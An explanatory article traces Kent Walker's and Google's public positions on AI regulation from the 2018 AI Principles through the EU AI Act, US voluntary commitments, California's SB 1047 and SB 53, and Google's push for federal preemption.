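# Kent Walker and Google's public positions on AI regulation

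## Walker's role and Google's rules for itself, 2018 to 2022

Kent Walker is president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and represents both companies to governments on artificial intelligence. After Stanford Law School, he worked as a federal prosecutor in San Francisco and Washington and started one of the first computer-crime units in the United States. He was then an executive at Netscape, AOL and eBay before joining Google in 2006. According to his biography at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations policy conference, he has since led the company's advocacy on competition, content, copyright and privacy.

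Walker's teams cover government and regulatory affairs, content policy, legal work, risk and compliance, according to a 2026 biography from GASA, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. The people who deal with regulators therefore report to him, which is the main reason to read his statements as company policy. He also oversaw the writing of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then chaired an internal review council. In August 2026, Google was preparing to move a roughly 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind laboratory into the global affairs organization, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Other people sign some of the company's AI documents, including the AI Principles, which chief executive Sundar Pichai announced.

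Frontier AI, a term from the later debates, means the most capable models at a given time, especially those that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction. Google uses the term in much the same way. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the severe risks of frontier models.

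Lawmakers who want to regulate only those models commonly identify them by a training-compute threshold. The law covers a model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, often 10^26. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A threshold is easy to write into a statute, but it measures the computation used to train a model and only indirectly what the model can do. Google's policy papers of 2019 and 2020 instead sort AI by its use, so a medical diagnosis needs more scrutiny than a film recommendation, whatever the size of the model.

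### The AI Principles and the review process

Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018, after a staff revolt. More than 4,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to assess drone video. Google had reportedly agreed not to renew the contract (Digital Trends, *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*).

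Google set out seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google should make it available only for uses that fit the other six. To judge a use, the company said it would look at the technology's main purpose, how unique it was, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something custom. It also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

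- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance tools that go beyond what international norms allow;
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognized human rights or international law.

Most of these have a qualifier. The ban on overall harm still let Google go ahead with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The list may not have ruled out Project Maven, since software that picks out objects in drone footage injures nobody directly, and the surveillance clause covers only surveillance that breaks international norms. Google also said that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Next Web, in *Google’s principles for developing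 AI aren’t good enough* (2018), called the policy "broad (and useless)". That criticism was fair for the balancing language but too harsh on the weapons clause, which was specific enough that Google had to delete it in 2025 when its position changed.

Because the rules were so general, their effect depended largely on who applied them. In its six-month update, Google described three tiers of review for new projects, products and deals. A responsible innovation team of researchers, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists made the initial assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on technical and practical questions, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including any that affected several products. Walker apparently led that council, since he chaired what the Internet Governance Forum calls the Advanced Technology Review Council.

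Reviewers estimated the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes for each product or deal. They completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, and most of the projects passed. Google altered some, including research on visual speech recognition (reading lips from video). To discourage misuse of that research, it spelled out the benefits for disabled users and the model's limits. It held back a few products.

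The company has published progress reports since then, which describe its activity better than its decisions. Google reported in the *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning. It conceded in the *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) that balancing the principles' requirements was among the hardest parts of applying them. It organized its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) around the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, whose headings are govern, map, measure and manage.

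The 2026 edition, which two other executives introduced in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), gives more detail about who decides. A launch review forum at DeepMind approves model releases, and separate forums review applications. An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. The stated test before a launch is whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks. In its account of these forums, Google doesn't define "appropriately", give the number of launches that reviewers stopped or delayed, or explain who prevails when they disagree. It also omits the total number of reviews, which it gave in 2018. Google discloses more about its most capable models. It tests them against published capability thresholds, and for Gemini 3 it issued a separate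 report on why it judged the model safe to release.

### Facial recognition and the external council

One of the products Google held back in 2018 was a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let customers build face-matching into their own software. Walker announced the decision on December 13, 2018, in a blog post that was mostly about Google's charitable AI work in Asia. Engadget covered it the same day in *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018). SC Media quoted Walker as saying that Google Cloud, unlike "some other companies", had chosen not to sell such a product "before working through important technology and policy questions". Rights activists praised the decision as a first step. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* placed Google closer to Microsoft than to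 Amazon.

This is probably the best evidence that the review process could cost Google money, because the company gave up revenue while a competitor kept selling. Google still cited the decision in its 2021 progress update, saying it had made it "despite potential business opportunities". But Walker had announced only a postponement, and only for general-purpose tools. He gave no end date or condition for lifting it, so no outsider could have held Google to it.

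Google had promised an advisory group of external experts in its six-month update, and on March 26, 2019, Walker announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The council was to meet four times that year, consider hard cases such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and have its discussions summarized in a public report.

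Its eight members included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Less than a year after Maven, Google also chose Dyan Gibbens, who ran an automation company with defense business and, according to the biographies that Google (2019) issued, had managed engineering on the Global Hawk military drone.

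The open letter concerned the eighth member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees demanded her removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Almost a thousand people had signed by April 1, including academics and others from the technology industry as well as Google staff, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to the top of Walker's post saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment", so the company was ending it and "going back to the drawing board".

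MIT Technology Review concluded that Google had meant the council to help its public image, and that the reaction showed how politicized the use of AI had become. The signatories objected to the council's makeup, but changing the members would not have fixed a deeper weakness. Google picked the members and could close the council with an editor's note, and Walker had promised only that their perspectives would "inform" the company's work. By 2026 Google was letting outside evaluators and the UK's AI Security Institute test its models before release, but the bodies it names as reviewing launches are still internal.

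### The 2019 white paper and the reply to the European Commission

While building these internal rules, Google also began telling governments what it wanted from them. It published *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* in January 2019 under the company's name, and Becker's Hospital Review attributed the accompanying blog post to two Google policy leads, so the wording is Google's and not Walker's. Google started from the position that existing law, self-regulation and co-regulation, in which companies and public bodies share the work, would be enough "in the vast majority of instances". Health regulators already covered medical AI, product liability law covered machines containing AI, and privacy and equality law applied whatever the technology. Google listed five areas where it did want guidance.

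| Area | What Google wanted from governments | Limit that Google attached |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Collections of good explanations; minimum standards for each sector | No more explanation than the stakes warrant |
| Fairness | Help in choosing between conflicting definitions of fairness | Too early for prescriptive metrics |
| Safety | Documentation standards that show due diligence; certification marks | Self-assessment in most sectors |
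| Human-AI collaboration | Red lines where a person must decide, such as criminal guilt | Human review of every output is seldom practical |
| Liability | A search for gaps in existing law; possible liability caps and insurance schemes | No general reform without proof that existing law fails |

Under the safety proposal, a company would test its own system against a standard, ideally an international one, and give itself a mark, as manufacturers do with the CE mark on electrical goods in Europe. The regulator for that sector could later ask for the paperwork and run its own checks if it had concerns. Medical devices and similar products would keep their stricter procedures. Google also wanted regulators to consider the downsides of not using AI, since a system that makes mistakes may still be safer than the people it replaces.

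Google was most guarded about liability. The European Commission was then considering strict liability for AI, under which an injured person would not have to prove that the maker was at fault. Google accepted that this might strengthen the position of users. It objected that developers would pay for problems they neither knew of nor controlled, and that joint liability, which lets a victim recover everything from any one defendant, would draw lawsuits toward large companies and give small suppliers less reason to be careful. The argument about incentives has some merit, though Google is also the kind of large defendant that the rule would expose.

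ETCentric ran the headline *Google's AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws*, and reported that outside experts found the paper a positive but preliminary step. The headline describes Google's default position correctly but omits an exception. Google wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". It meant uses that irrevocably raise the scale of possible harm and on which reasonable people disagree, such as a new kind of weapon or the end of anonymity in a crowd. For these uses, Google wrote, the decision "rests with government". This is the closest the paper comes to the later case for special rules on frontier AI, although Google was describing uses, not models.

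Other later positions are easier to recognize in the 2019 paper. Google warned that a "global patchwork" of rules would slow development, a complaint it later made about differing US state laws. It proposed international norms on a "self-regulatory or co-regulatory" model, seven years before it asked for a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI. It also relied on sector regulators, as the later hub-and-spoke model does, but the paper did not include that model's central technical body, which advises existing agencies as they regulate AI in their own fields.

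In its AI White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission gave Google a concrete proposal to respond to. The Commission suggested that "high-risk" applications should have to pass a mandatory assessment before reaching the market, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explained. An application would count as high-risk only if it was in a risky sector and the particular use was also likely to create significant risk.

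Google filed its reply in May 2020 and summarized it in *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, a post whose words Business Insider India attributed to Walker. He welcomed the "proportionate, risk-based approach" and agreed that some uses needed extra scrutiny, but asked for changes to the binding parts. He wanted the definition of high risk to be "more carefully nuanced", and existing regulators to fold AI into the reviews they already ran to avoid duplicate checks. For the "(probably) rare" high-risk uses that no existing rule covered, he proposed that governments publish criteria for due diligence and that companies assess themselves against them, document the risks and perhaps face further scrutiny after launch. In those cases, self-assessment would have replaced the compulsory assessment the Commission proposed.

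Google later listed most of this as recommendations: regulating by sector and building on existing rules, matching the rules to the risk, making standards work across borders, and holding AI to the same standard as the alternatives to it. The last recommendation also dates back to 2019, when Google compared an AI system with a cancer specialist who suspects that a patient's tumor has returned but struggles to explain the intuition. The system might at least produce biomarker levels and the scans of 100 similar patients, and Google saw no reason to demand a fuller explanation from it than from the doctor.

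## Policy agendas and voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians were debating whether to slow AI down. In March 2023, an open letter with thousands of signatories asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Walker (2023) opposed a halt, writing in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* that calls for one were "unlikely to be successful or effective" and risked leaving those who heeded them behind. The post, published on May 19, 2023, introduced a Google white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which grouped its requests to governments under opportunity, responsibility and security.

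### The May 2023 agenda

Under the opportunity pillar, Google wanted governments to fund basic research, including work on AI safety, and to give academics and small companies access to computing power and datasets. It asked for easier visas for AI specialists, retraining for displaced workers, and benefits that employees could carry between jobs. It also sought a legal framework for training models on personal data on the open web, and clarity about who is liable when someone misuses an AI system. Google proposed a "safe harbor" in competition law for joint safety research, since rivals who coordinate can otherwise face antitrust claims.

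The responsibility pillar contained the proposed binding rules. Google defined a high-risk system as one intended for uses that could significantly harm people or property, or cut off access to essential services. Developers of such systems would have to document intended uses and known risks, obtain a risk assessment, and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. Companies that broke the rules would face proportionate penalties after a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Agencies would explain how their existing powers applied to AI and report regularly on what they lacked the capacity to oversee.

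This went further than the self-assessment Google had proposed to the European Commission in 2020. But the assessors could be "independent internal or external experts", so a company could still use its own staff. Maginative's *Google's Policy Agenda for Responsible AI Deserves Consideration and Critique* called the suggestions reasonable and asked for wider public scrutiny, especially from marginalized groups.

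On security, Google asked for export controls on particular AI applications and on organizations whose support for AI research could threaten global security. It also wanted companies and governments to share information about vulnerabilities, and it wanted to make it easier for governments to buy AI. Near the end of the list, it suggested that governments "consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" above which AI systems might need additional oversight. The suggestion was tentative, but it departed from Google's earlier practice of classifying AI only by its use.

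### Hub and spoke, or a department of AI

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable and received roughly 1,447 comments (NTIA, 2023). In its comment, quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), Google supported "a hub-and-spoke approach" and opposed a "Department of AI". A central agency such as NIST, the hub, would pass technical knowledge to the regulators of each sector, the spokes.

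If a company made a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of cancer, NIST would work out how to measure its error rate and how to check whether it performed worse for some groups of patients. The Food and Drug Administration, which already regulates medical devices, would decide how much evidence the company needed and whether the program could go on sale. If the same company sold software for approving loans, banking regulators could draw on the same technical advice but would apply their own credit rules, and NIST would not approve either product.

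Walker preferred this because, he told The Washington Post, AI would affect so many sectors that "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances in each of those areas". Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI* repeated his remarks. The free-market R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’* supported him for a different reason, warning that regulators who focus on worst cases end up treating new products as "guilty until proven innocent".

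In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a license. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed a new agency and licensing that month. A general-purpose model would need a license before release, whatever products other companies later built on it. This scheme could operate alongside hub-and-spoke regulation. If the X-ray program ran on a sufficiently powerful model, the new agency would license that model and the FDA would still judge the medical device. Walker nonetheless argued that hub-and-spoke would suit AI's varied uses better than a uniform approach under one dedicated agency, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*.

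The two schemes differ most over general-purpose products. A patient can show an X-ray to an ordinary chatbot that its developer never presented as a medical device. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety law, criticized Google's model on this point in its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024). The group argued that if one AI can act as a therapist, an investment adviser and a pharmacist, dividing its regulation among 20 agencies creates red tape and leaves none of them with enough expertise.

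Another problem was that the hub, NIST, has no authority to enforce the voluntary standards it writes, as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out. Consumer Reports preferred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can bring cases against companies. Google could answer that enforcement is the spokes' job. That is true of the X-ray program, where the FDA has legal powers, but no spoke covers a general-purpose model that falls outside every sector.

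### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On July 21, 2023, Google and six other companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make new models misbehave before release, a practice called red-teaming. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, and prioritize both research on social risks and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises about specific models applied only to models more powerful than any then on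 the market, so Google's existing models were exempt from them.

In Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, the company credited itself with "significant progress". Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which the laboratory wrote at the British government's request, gives more detail about its practice. It was developing tests for dangerous abilities in biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. It was also exploring a procedure for future models:

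1. Before training, staff would predict a model's performance from similar earlier models, allow a margin for error, and assign it a risk category.
2. During training, they would check that the model was not significantly exceeding the prediction.
3. After training, they would apply the safeguards for that category. Anyone who wanted to relax them would have to submit the model to an expert committee.

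Google DeepMind thought that current models were unlikely to need such measures. The procedure depends on good tests, and the laboratory acknowledged that designing them was an open scientific problem.

Five days after the White House event, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. Its aims were to identify good safety practices, advance safety research and standardized testing, and help companies and governments share information. It resembled the Global Forum on AI that Google had proposed in May and modeled on an industry forum against online terrorism that Walker had once chaired. Google had called for a "multistakeholder partnership" in its white paper, but the new forum's founding members were all AI developers.

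No agency could fine Google for missing one of these targets. The FTC can pursue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, but it would struggle to prove that a firm had failed to "prioritize" research or had tested too little. Walker gave a partial reply in an interview with Kat Duffy in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that AI needed social norms as well as laws, and pointed to norms from the 1980s that still guide genetic experiments involving people. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because US institutions that ignored federal guidelines on gene research could lose government funding. Google had conceded in its earlier recommendations on regulation that "while self-regulation is vital, it is not enough".

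### Biden's order, the Safety Institute and the summits

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and to share their red-teaming results. Walker welcomed the order and, at a panel hosted by The Hill, included it among signs that governments were converging on core principles, a process he said was going "surprisingly well" (The Hill, *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*). In June 2024 he praised it for giving regulators "detailed guidance", without mentioning the compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

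The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST shortly after the order, to evaluate advanced models and develop guidance. The institute was close to the hub Google had described, with technical staff and no power to block a release. Google supported it most clearly in 2024, when the company endorsed a bill to establish the institute in law.

Walker was also positive about the international summits on AI safety. In *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, an essay for the Aspen Security Forum, he cited the meetings at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024 as evidence that governments were "harmonizing rules". In Seoul, Google and 15 other companies promised to publish frontier AI frameworks, which are plans for identifying and reducing the severe risks of their most capable models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February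 2025. Google had released its first framework just before Seoul and updated it days before Paris. Governments were less aligned by the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

### The Opportunity Agenda

Less than two weeks after Bletchley, Google published its *AI Opportunity Agenda*, a paper with a different emphasis. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, Walker (2023) wrote that it was time to "widen the aperture" and think about "opportunities to seize" as well as harms to avoid. The paper built on the three pillars from May and developed the first of them, dividing it into three parts.

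The part on infrastructure and innovation called for a Global Resource for AI Research, which would offer researchers more computing power and data than the planned US equivalent. It also asked for trade rules that let data cross borders. For the workforce, Google proposed a global AI Corps to train people in their communities, AI teaching in schools, flexible immigration for experts, and a safety net with tailored retraining for workers displaced by AI. To spread adoption, Google proposed that governments train their own technical staff, recruit from industry through fellowships, set up a central team of AI experts to advise agencies, and help small businesses with coaching, grants and cheap loans.

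In a two-page American version, Google asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the national research resource in law. Several of these requests would also benefit Google commercially, because it sells cloud computing and AI tools and needs data to train its models.

Risk appears mainly as disruption to jobs and as a question of legal responsibility. According to Search Engine Journal, Google wanted a risk-based approach that would determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user was liable for a given harm. Walker told Fox Business, in *Google releases 'AI Opportunity Agenda' for policymakers*, that responsibility and opportunity were "two sides of the same coin". In his November post, he acknowledged the need for guardrails and referred to the work of the G7, the United Nations and the White House. He did not repeat the suggestion, made in May, of thresholds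 for advanced models, or discuss testing whether such models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. He said little about the severe risks that Google DeepMind had described to the British government weeks earlier.

### The defender's dilemma and election misinformation

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Google argued that AI could reverse the "defender's dilemma" in computer security, in which an attacker needs to find only one way into a system while its defenders have to protect all of it all the time. People cannot inspect every line of code or every alert, but AI can work through them quickly and cheaply. Google therefore expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, by finding flaws first, analyzing malicious software and speeding up the response to break-ins. In his Aspen essay, Walker was "optimistic that AI can tilt the scales in favor of the defenders",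 provided that democracies adopted it quickly.

The same tools also help attackers. Google had warned in its May 2023 white paper that AI would enable more sophisticated attacks by a wider range of people, including some who don't work for a government. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every affected organization has to install it, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it immediately. Defenders therefore gain an advantage only if they can repair flaws about as fast as AI finds them.

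Google also took steps against AI-generated election misinformation. From November 2023 it required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic images and sound, and it later restricted its chatbot's answers about elections. In Munich it signed an accord with other technology companies against deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections. It also joined C2PA, a coalition that sets a standard for recording where digital content came from. These measures work best on people who follow the rules, since someone making a deepfake to deceive voters can use another company's tools and leave out the label.

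### Seven principles and five bills

On June 26, 2024, as legislators "from Connecticut to California" were proposing AI laws, Walker (2024) summarized Google's position in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*. The Center for AI Policy responded point by point two weeks later.

| Principle | What Walker proposed | Center for AI Policy's response |
|---|---|---|
| Support responsible innovation | Fund research and safeguards together | Agrees |
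| Focus on outputs | Prevent harmful results; leave fast-changing technical methods alone | Too late for catastrophic risks |
| Strike a sound copyright balance | Allow training on public data, with an opt-out for websites | Agrees |
| Plug gaps in existing laws | Legislate only where current law falls short | New harms, such as deepfake pornography, may need their own laws |
| Empower existing agencies | Make "every agency an AI agency" | Suits specialized AI, not general-purpose models |
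| Adopt a hub-and-spoke model | Put technical expertise in an agency like NIST | Agrees only if the hub has regulatory authority |
| Strive for alignment | Set national rules that fit international standards | Agrees |

The second principle, in effect "outputs, not inputs", became the most important in later debates. Walker argued that regulators who tried to manage deep-learning techniques would fall behind the science and block useful work. He wanted "intervention at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors". The Center for AI Policy replied that harmless outputs can be misleading. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produces nothing dangerous, but similar methods could help someone design a poison or a virus. The group wanted outside auditors to check very large training runs, such as those using $100 million of computing power, before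 anything had gone wrong.

The effect of regulating outputs depends on what counts as an output. If a tester asks an unreleased model for help with a weapon and grades the answer, the test examines an output, and a law could require it without regulating the training method. Google had promised tests of this kind at the White House. But "points of actual harm" suggests waiting until harm occurs, which would be too late for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Biden's reporting threshold, which Walker had not criticized, was based on inputs.

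Walker applied similar reasoning to liability in the Aspen essay. He wrote that developers should be responsible for using reasonable development processes and explaining their models' limits, while deployers and users should be responsible for misuse that they control. In the X-ray example, the developer would be at fault if it hid a known weakness, and the hospital would be at fault if it ignored the developer's warning against using the program on certain patients.

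Walker also endorsed five bills from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy roadmap that followed nine forums with outside experts, the first of which he had attended. PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* named two of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. The roadmap refers to five bills by title, which are evidently the ones he meant:

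- The CREATE AI Act would authorize a national research resource.
- The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorize the AI Safety Institute to promote voluntary standards, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI* explained, and create testbeds with national laboratories.
- The AI Grand Challenges Act would fund prize competitions.
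- The Small Business Technological Advancement Act would clarify that companies can spend certain government-backed loans on software and cloud services.
- The Workforce DATA Act would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the effects of automation on jobs.

As the senators and the committee described them, none of the five bills on Walker's list would require a developer to test a model, disclose a risk or pay a penalty. Google had accepted all three duties for high-risk systems in May 2023, but it did not back a bill to impose them on this occasion. The roadmap left more room for such rules than Walker's list did, because the senators encouraged committees to consider regulating models by capability and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release.

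The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and the CREATE AI Act on July 31, 2024, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), but neither became law before that Congress ended. Senators revived the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. By then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the Safety Institute CAISI, removing "safety" from its name. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) described its new role as the industry's main point of contact for AI testing and joint research.

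## Positions on binding rules and military work, late 2023 to early 2026

While Congress considered bills that left developers' safety duties voluntary, the European Union was negotiating binding rules. Its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk. By November 2023, a main dispute was over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Negotiators from the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states hoped to reach a deal on December 6, according to The Star's *AI legal framework needs to promote innovation, senior Google executive says* (2023).

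### The EU AI Act

On November 28, Walker told the European Business Summit in Brussels that governments should race for "the best AI regulations, not the first AI regulations". In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, Walker (2023) said good rules would be proportionate to risk, build on existing law and pass "competitiveness checks". He said lawmakers would have to make hard trade-offs, such as between explainability and accuracy. He cited an estimate from a Google-commissioned report that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion to the EU economy. He also listed the AI Act among the government efforts that encouraged him, so he was asking Europe to take more care over the law rather than drop it.

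Walker didn't mention foundation models in the speech. Google had been more specific in position papers for the member states. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels lobbying watchdog, obtained some of these papers and described them in *Byte by byte* (2023). In early September, Google wrote that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses".

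In October, negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whatever their use. Developers in this tier would have needed a strategy for reducing risks and regular independent audits. About ten companies would have qualified, including Google. Google urged negotiators to reject the tier, which it compared to regulating the details of a car's production instead of crash-testing the car. The comparison is a valid objection to rules on training methods, but an outside audit of a finished model is rather like a crash test. In May, Google had suggested that governments consider size or capability thresholds for additional oversight, and it was now opposing a concrete version of that idea.

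Google lobbied senior European Commission officials on AI more often than any other organization in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory counted ten meetings between the company and commissioners or their staff, compared with twelve for all civil society groups combined. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 such meetings, 185 of them with industry. The technology sector's annual lobbying budget had risen from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million.

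These figures measure access better than influence. In November, the watchdog concluded prematurely that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models. In December, negotiators agreed to put duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Google therefore lost the argument over whether to regulate models by capability, although the final Act does not require independent audits of models with systemic risk, only that developers evaluate them.

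### The Code of Practice and later changes to the Act

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms. The Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, is a voluntary guide to meeting them, for instance by summarizing the content used for training. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, for developers whether or not they had signed the code.

Three days earlier, Google announced that it would sign. The post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, gives no author in its text, but China Daily (2025) and other outlets attributed it to Walker. He wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI, and objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google nevertheless signed the Code without opting out of any measure, according to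 MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties, and was then the only large US technology company to have done so, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Meta still had to obey the Act, but would have to find its own way to prove its compliance. Google had broadly similar complaints, but accepted commitments it disliked in return for a recognized way to show compliance.

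In early 2025, while experts were still drafting the EU's AI Code of Practice, Google cast doubt on whether it would take part, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft. Walker wrote in July that the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began". His comment is consistent with the watchdogs' claim that industry pressure weakened the Code, but it doesn't show which changes Google obtained.

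In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, including a postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. In January 2026 the same two watchdogs claimed that the package was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies, singling out Meta and Google, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Their claim does not show that Google endorsed any particular amendment, but Walker's public complaints about slow approvals and competitiveness suggest that he favors lighter rules.

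### State laws and federal preemption

California came close to passing a frontier AI law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

Developers would have had to test whether such a model could enable a mass-casualty event, a highly damaging cyberattack or an attack on public infrastructure, or help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would also have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*.

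Google told lawmakers in a letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Like Meta and Microsoft, it said little about the whistleblower protections, and it declined to comment on them to the press. The bill's opponents publicly objected mostly to its testing and safety provisions.

Industry groups gave more detailed objections in the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). CCIA, a trade association to which Google belongs, posted the letter on its website. The groups opposed the shutdown requirement, identity checks on cloud customers, and what they called "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". Google may not have shared every objection. It had already promised the White House that it would test for similar dangers, so the bill's tests should have been relatively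 easy for it to accept, but SB 1047 would have added penalties for failure. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told LAist that the companies' worry was liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. His objection was close to Google's argument in Brussels. He then appointed a group of experts to propose a different framework, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

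Before that bill reached a final vote, Google, though not Walker by name, asked the federal government to override laws like it. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted on March 13, 2025, for the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, called for federal preemption of "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". The company argued that regulating such models was "properly a federal prerogative" and that differing state rules would slow development. State legislatures and Congress had 781 AI bills pending that month, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025).

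There is a reasonable case for preemption, since a frontier model is the same product in every state and its worst risks are national. But the federal rules Google proposed in exchange were mostly voluntary. The Commerce Department and NIST would design voluntary evaluations, write guidelines on security and safe scaling, and help build a private testing industry. Google also proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on narrow national security tests and other countries would accept the results. Google's plan could therefore have preempted a state safety law before Congress passed a binding one to replace it.

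In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Both laws require large developers to publish frontier AI frameworks and report serious safety incidents, and both allow fines. Neither includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Both are much closer than SB 1047 to what Google was already doing, since it had published its own framework in 2024.

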